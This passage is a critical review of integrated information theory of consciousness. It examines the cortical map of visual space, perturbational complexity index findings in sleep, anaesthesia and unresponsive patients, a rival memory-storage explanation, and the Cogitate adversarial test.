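A further objection concerns the brain areas that are supposed to do the work. Haun and Tononi propose that grid-like areas towards the back of the cortex, including early visual cortex, are the substrate of experienced space. Early visual cortex devotes far more room to the centre of gaze than to the periphery. A standard approximation for the length of cortex devoted to each degree of the visual field is

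M = k / (E + a)

where E is the angle from the centre of gaze, k is a constant, and a is about 0.75 degrees in humans. At the centre, M is k/0.75, and 10 degrees away it is k/10.75, which is about 14 times smaller. A coin does not look 14 times wider when you turn your eyes towards it.

Haun and Tononi's definition of size makes the mismatch worse. In their row of units, every unbroken stretch counts as a distinction. A stretch of 14 units contains 14 · 15 / 2 = 105 unbroken stretches, whereas a single unit contains only one. If the cortex were a uniform grid, the coin's felt size would change even more than the cortical map suggests. Haun and Tononi can reply that the cortex is not uniform. They expect the geometry of experienced space to depend on the exact pattern of connections, which varies with distance from the centre of gaze. These differences might cancel out the enlargement, but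 Haun and Tononi have not shown that they do.

Haun also defended IIT in a commentary, and the critics conceded that the centre of gaze takes up a large share of the visual field when the field is measured in "just noticeable differences", the smallest differences a person can detect. People can tell positions apart much more finely there than at the edge. But this share reflects how much detail people see, and a coin can show more detail without looking larger, so IIT still needs a separate account of apparent size.

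If the connections between units determine how space feels, as the grid proposal holds, then strengthening them should shrink the experienced distance between two points. Haun and Tononi describe an experiment in which their group repeatedly flashed pairs of points together to strengthen the sideways connections between the corresponding places in the cortex. After this training, other points, spaced further apart, looked closer together than before. The result fits the prediction, but it would also fit a theory on which those connections simply change how the brain estimates distance. It is therefore stronger evidence that the connections matter than that IIT is true.

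The psychologist Max Velmans agreed with the critics that projective geometry captures the spatial side of experience better than integrated information does. But he argued that it is neither identical to consciousness nor sufficient for it, because such a theory can describe the forms consciousness takes without explaining why it exists. The critics' own method of argument also suggests that projective geometry isn't sufficient, since a video game projects a scene from a point of view many times a second and few people think the game is conscious. The critics could claim only that a point of view is necessary for consciousness, but they would then have to explain away the dreams and meditative states in which, according to Albantakis and colleagues, people have experiences without any sense of space or self.

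## Whether brain evidence separates consciousness from memory storage

Nobody can calculate Φ for a human brain, so researchers use a stand-in, the perturbational complexity index (PCI), which measures the complexity of the brain's electrical response to a magnetic pulse. PCI is high in people who report experiences and low in people who don't, and IIT's supporters count this as evidence for the theory. Merker, Williford and Rudrauf think such measures may instead reflect memory storage in the cortex.

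### The cortex as a memory store

The areas of the cortex do different jobs (differentiation) but are densely connected (integration). The critics argue that the cortex needs both to store memories coherently.

The memory of a dinner includes faces, voices, tastes and the layout of a room, which different cortical areas handle. The brain has to link those areas to keep the memory whole, and it has to fit the new memory in among older ones without damaging them. Much of this happens through systems consolidation, the gradual reorganisation of memories across the cortex for lasting storage.

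The critics' explanation could be right even if memory and consciousness are different things. An anaesthetic that stops cortical areas from communicating could remove both at once. A measure of that communication would then fall whenever people lost consciousness, even if it reflected only the state of the memory system. To tell whether the measure tracks consciousness or memory, researchers need cases in which people have one without the other.

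### How PCI works

To measure PCI, researchers hold a magnetic coil against the scalp and send a brief pulse through the skull. The pulse makes neurons in a patch of cortex fire, and the activity spreads to the areas this patch can influence. Casali (2013), in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*, recorded the first 300 milliseconds of the response with 60 scalp electrodes (electroencephalography, or EEG) and averaged it over many pulses.

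A computer model then estimated where in the cortex the activity came from. A statistical test turned these estimates into a grid with a row for each location and a column for each moment. A cell contains 1 if the pulse caused significant activity at that place and time, and 0 otherwise.

The last step is to compress the grid, much as a computer shrinks a file:

PCI = c · log₂L / (L · H)

Here L is the number of cells and c is the number of distinct patterns that the compression algorithm finds. H corrects for the amount of activity. It equals 1 when half the cells are active and about 0.47 when one in ten is. The averaging matters because a grid filled at random would score close to 1, and averaging removes most of the activity that the pulse did not cause.

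In one volunteer, Casali found a PCI of 0.51 during wakefulness. During non-REM sleep, when vivid dreams are less common than in REM sleep, the same pulse set off only a short, local response, and PCI fell to 0.21. A stronger pulse activated much of the cortex, but the areas all responded in much the same way, so the grid compressed well and PCI rose only to 0.23.

### What the studies found

Casali analysed 208 recordings from 52 people, 20 of whom had severe brain injuries. Patients in a vegetative state open their eyes but show only reflexes, whereas minimally conscious patients show small signs of awareness that come and go. Locked-in patients are aware but almost completely paralysed.

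| State | People | Range of PCI |
|---|---|---|
| Awake and healthy | 32 | 0.44–0.67 |
| Non-REM sleep | 6 | 0.18–0.28 |
| Deep sedation with midazolam | 6 | 0.23–0.31 |
| Xenon anaesthesia | 6 | 0.12–0.31 |
| Propofol anaesthesia | 6 | 0.13–0.30 |
| Lighter propofol sedation | 6 | 0.34–0.42 |
| Vegetative state | 6 | 0.19–0.31 |
| Minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.32–0.49 |
| Locked-in syndrome | 2 | 0.51–0.62 |

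The healthy volunteers' waking scores did not overlap with their scores in sleep or under full anaesthesia. Casali also measured one person in REM sleep, who scored 0.46 and reported a dream on waking.

Ketamine allows a better test, because it can leave people unresponsive while they dream. In *Consciousness and Complexity during Unresponsiveness Induced by Propofol, Xenon, and Ketamine*, Sarasso, Boly and colleagues (2015) gave three groups of six healthy volunteers propofol, xenon or ketamine until they stopped responding. Average PCI was 0.24 under propofol and 0.17 under xenon, but 0.44 under ketamine, close to that group's waking average of 0.48. All six people given ketamine described long, vivid dreams afterwards. Nobody in the other two groups reported an experience, though one person given xenon had a vague impression of having felt something just before waking.

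These results show that PCI does not simply measure whether people respond to their surroundings, so researchers could try it on patients who can't respond. In *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*, Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues (2016) first chose a cut-off of 0.31 using 150 people who could later say whether they had been conscious. The cut-off separated the conscious from the unconscious conditions without error, but this is less impressive because they had chosen it to fit the same data.

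The patients were a fairer test of the same cut-off. Casarotto and colleagues used it to detect 36 of 38 minimally conscious patients, a sensitivity of 94.7%, but 9 of 43 vegetative patients also scored above it. *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients Using the Perturbational Complexity Index* reports a similar sensitivity of 92% in an independently collected sample of 24 patients. In that sample, 4 of 11 unresponsive patients had high scores.

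Those 13 unresponsive patients may be conscious but unable to show it, or PCI may be wrong about them. The critics' explanation adds another possibility, that the patients experience nothing but their memory networks still work. Nobody can check which is true, because the patients can't report anything. *Covert brain complexity in the intensive care unit* (Fecchio, Schreier and colleagues, 2026) has the same problem. It reports on one critically ill patient in whom PCI found possible signs of consciousness that behavioural tests and brain scans had missed.

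Low scores can mislead too. Ziemann, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*, warn that a pulse aimed at badly damaged cortex may produce no response. A low score may then reflect where the researchers placed the coil more than the patient's level of consciousness.

The perturbational complexity index (PCI) is one of many measures of brain complexity. *Consciousness and complexity* (Sarasso, Casali and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 182 studies that used various such measures. Every study that compared conscious with unconscious states found higher complexity in the conscious ones. This is strong evidence of a correlation, but the critics' memory explanation also predicts it.

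### Trying to separate the two

In their commentary, Marcello Massimini, whose laboratory in Milan helped to develop PCI, and his colleagues offered two kinds of evidence against the critics. PCI is high in dreaming, under ketamine and in minimally conscious patients, even though these people face few of the demands of waking life or have poorer memory. It is low in non-REM sleep, even though the brain is consolidating memories then.

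The critics replied that if people can recall a dream, their brains must have stored it. This is a good answer to the ketamine result, since all six volunteers described their dreams a few minutes after recovering and confirmed them an hour later. It also exposes a limit of the whole approach, which can't distinguish a dream that leaves no memory from no dream at all. In Sarasso and colleagues' review, people count as conscious only if they report an experience at the time or afterwards, or at least behave as if they are aware.

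But the reply shows only that the volunteers formed a memory that lasted an hour. Systems consolidation can take weeks or years, and recalling a dream soon after waking does not show that consolidation was under way during the dream. The critics need to say which stage of memory storage PCI is supposed to track.

Forgetting also makes the low scores harder to interpret. Sarasso and Boly's team thought it unlikely that all 12 volunteers given propofol or xenon had forgotten their dreams, because they were healthy, had received only one drug and answered questions soon after recovering. However, propofol impairs memory even at doses that leave people awake, so healthy volunteers could still have forgotten. The propofol result fits a loss of consciousness, a loss of memory or both.

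Antonio Zadra and Daniel Levitin also introduced evidence about sleep to the exchange. People dream during some periods of non-REM sleep but not others, so researchers can compare dreaming with dreamless sleep without giving a drug. In *Consciousness and cortical responsiveness*, Nieminen, Gosseries and colleagues (2016) made this comparison with six people over 29 nights. They delivered magnetic pulses during non-REM sleep, then woke the sleepers and asked what had been going through their minds.

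Of 187 usable answers, 70 described an experience, 39 came from people sure they had experienced something but unable to say what, and 78 came from people sure they had experienced nothing. After pulses that preceded a report of experience, the brain's response was smaller and stayed in step with the pulse for longer (a median of 190 milliseconds in one frequency band, against 159). Nieminen and colleagues did not calculate PCI, but the difference is in the direction IIT's supporters would expect.

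The 39 answers in which sleepers reported an experience but no content are the most relevant to the critics. If the brain's response before these answers resembled its response before recalled dreams, poor storage of the details would have made little difference. If it resembled the response before reports of nothing, that would support the memory explanation. Nieminen and colleagues combined the 39 with the 70, so their main result can't distinguish between these possibilities. Even a separate analysis would not rule out memory altogether, because the sleepers at least remembered that they had been experiencing something.

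The critics have a harder time explaining why PCI is low in non-REM sleep if memory consolidation continues then. They replied that consolidation also happens during waking, which is true, but this explains only why PCI could be high in waking.

Defenders of the critique could give a better answer by appealing to timing. During non-REM sleep, cortical neurons alternate between active and silent periods, and memory consolidation may depend on short bursts of coordinated activity. Researchers average the brain's response over many pulses delivered at irregular times, so they could miss those bursts. Nieminen and colleagues note that the size of the response depends on when the pulse arrives within a slow brain wave. An experiment that timed pulses to the bursts could test this.

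| Case | PCI if it tracks consciousness | PCI if it tracks storage | Observed so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness and storage | High | High | High, in waking and in recalled dreams |
| Neither | Low | Low | Low under propofol and xenon, if the volunteers really experienced nothing |
| Consciousness without storage | High | Low | No clear case |
| Storage without consciousness | Low | High | Low in non-REM sleep, but the two sides dispute what this shows |

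People with memory disorders might seem to provide the missing evidence that separates consciousness from memory storage. *Evaluating Alzheimer's disease with the TMS-EEG perturbation complexity index* (Hagan, Buss and colleagues, 2026) compared 28 people with Alzheimer's disease with 27 healthy people. It used a newer version of PCI that counts how often the brain's response moves between different states and has a different scale from the original. The patients averaged 20.1 and the healthy group 28.2.

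The lower score in Alzheimer's patients is what the critics would predict, because the patients were conscious but had poor memories. However, Alzheimer's disease damages much of the cortex and also impairs attention and planning. Hagan and colleagues suggest that the lower score reflects a general decline in conscious mental processes. The study therefore gives the critics some support but does not isolate the effect of poor memory.

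A low dose of midazolam might be a better test, since it can leave people awake and talking but unable to remember the conversation later. Casali measured PCI only at a dose that made volunteers unresponsive. A normal waking score at the lower dose would count against the idea that PCI tracks the formation of new memories. The critics could still say that PCI tracks the cortex's capacity for storage, which a drug might leave intact while blocking its use. To make their explanation testable, they would have to say in advance what would reduce that capacity without reducing consciousness.

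Marshall Devor and colleagues suggested in their commentary that consciousness may instead depend on the brainstem. In earlier experiments, Devor had found that a tiny injection of anaesthetic into one part of a rat's brainstem produced a state like general anaesthesia. This shows that the brainstem can switch consciousness off, but not that consciousness resides there. The perturbational complexity index (PCI), which measures the complexity of the brain's response to magnetic pulses, is poorly suited to settling the question because the pulses mainly stimulate the brain's surface.

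### How far PCI stands in for Φ

The critics also denied that PCI's success supports IIT in particular. PCI reflects only two of the theory's five postulates, integration and information (differentiation), and Tononi and colleagues had insisted on all five. PCI also measures the brain at the scale that EEG can conveniently record, whereas IIT requires finding the scale at which Φ is highest.

PCI and Φ differ in more than precision. In principle, a pulse could set off a complex response in a network whose signals run only forwards, if each part reacted differently. The network's PCI could then be high even though its Φ would be 0. PCI also doesn't apply the exclusion rule, so it can't identify which set of neurons is conscious.

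The critics are right that the evidence supports a broader idea than IIT. In 1998, before Φ existed, Tononi and Gerald Edelman proposed that consciousness needs both integration and differentiation, and supporters of other theories can accept this. But the difference between PCI and Φ also weakens the memory argument, because even if an experiment showed that PCI tracks memory storage, Φ might not.

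### Tests across rival theories

In their commentary, the neuroscientist David Eagleman and his colleagues called for independent researchers to test competing theories on shared data. The critics doubted that this could settle their dispute with Tononi, because the two sides disagree about what a theory of consciousness has to explain. Data might show which brain areas are active when someone sees a face, but not whether a theory must also explain the point of view from which the person sees it.

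The Cogitate Consortium later ran an experiment close to what Eagleman and colleagues had wanted, and published it in *Nature* in 2025 as *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. Supporters of IIT and of global neuronal workspace theory agreed in advance on the design and on their predictions, and researchers committed to neither theory carried out the experiment. According to the workspace theory, people become conscious of something when a network that includes the front of the brain makes it available to many other brain systems.

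The consortium showed 256 people clearly visible faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. It recorded brain activity with functional MRI in 120 of them and with magnetoencephalography, which detects the brain's magnetic fields, in 102. The other 34 were patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls for medical reasons, and the consortium recorded from those electrodes.

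IIT's supporters expected the back of the cortex to carry the information about what people saw, so that adding signals from the front would not improve a computer's guesses about the image. They also expected activity at the back to last as long as the image did. The results broadly matched both predictions. But IIT's supporters had also predicted that areas specialised for faces and objects would stay synchronised with early visual areas while the image was on screen, and the consortium did not find this. The workspace theory did no better. Its supporters expected a burst of frontal activity when an image disappeared, but this was mostly absent.

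The consortium did not find the synchrony that IIT predicted, which counts against the theory's account of how the visual cortex produces experience. However, few of the patients' electrodes lay in early visual areas, so the consortium could have missed it. Neither the failed prediction nor the successful ones tested Φ itself, because nobody calculated it and the predictions also assumed that the wiring at the back of the cortex gives that region a high Φ. The participants consciously saw every image, so the experiment could not show what distinguishes conscious from unconscious brains. The consortium also did not vary memory storage, so the results do not bear on the critics' rival explanation.

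These limits became part of a public dispute in September 2023, a few months after the consortium announced its first results, when 124 researchers signed an open letter that called IIT pseudoscience. They argued that the experiment had tested only side assumptions, some of which other theories share, and that the theory as a whole was untested. In *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025, some of the signatories argued again that IIT's core claims cannot be tested empirically, while Tononi and colleagues defended it as a scientific theory with testable predictions.

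The signatories had a point about the *Nature* experiment, but not everything IIT says about brains is "untestable". For example, Haun and Tononi's prediction about disabling connections in visual areas could prove false. Scientists also routinely need extra assumptions to test a theory. IIT's supporters might blame those assumptions whenever a prediction fails, but they can reduce that risk by stating beforehand which failures would count against Φ.
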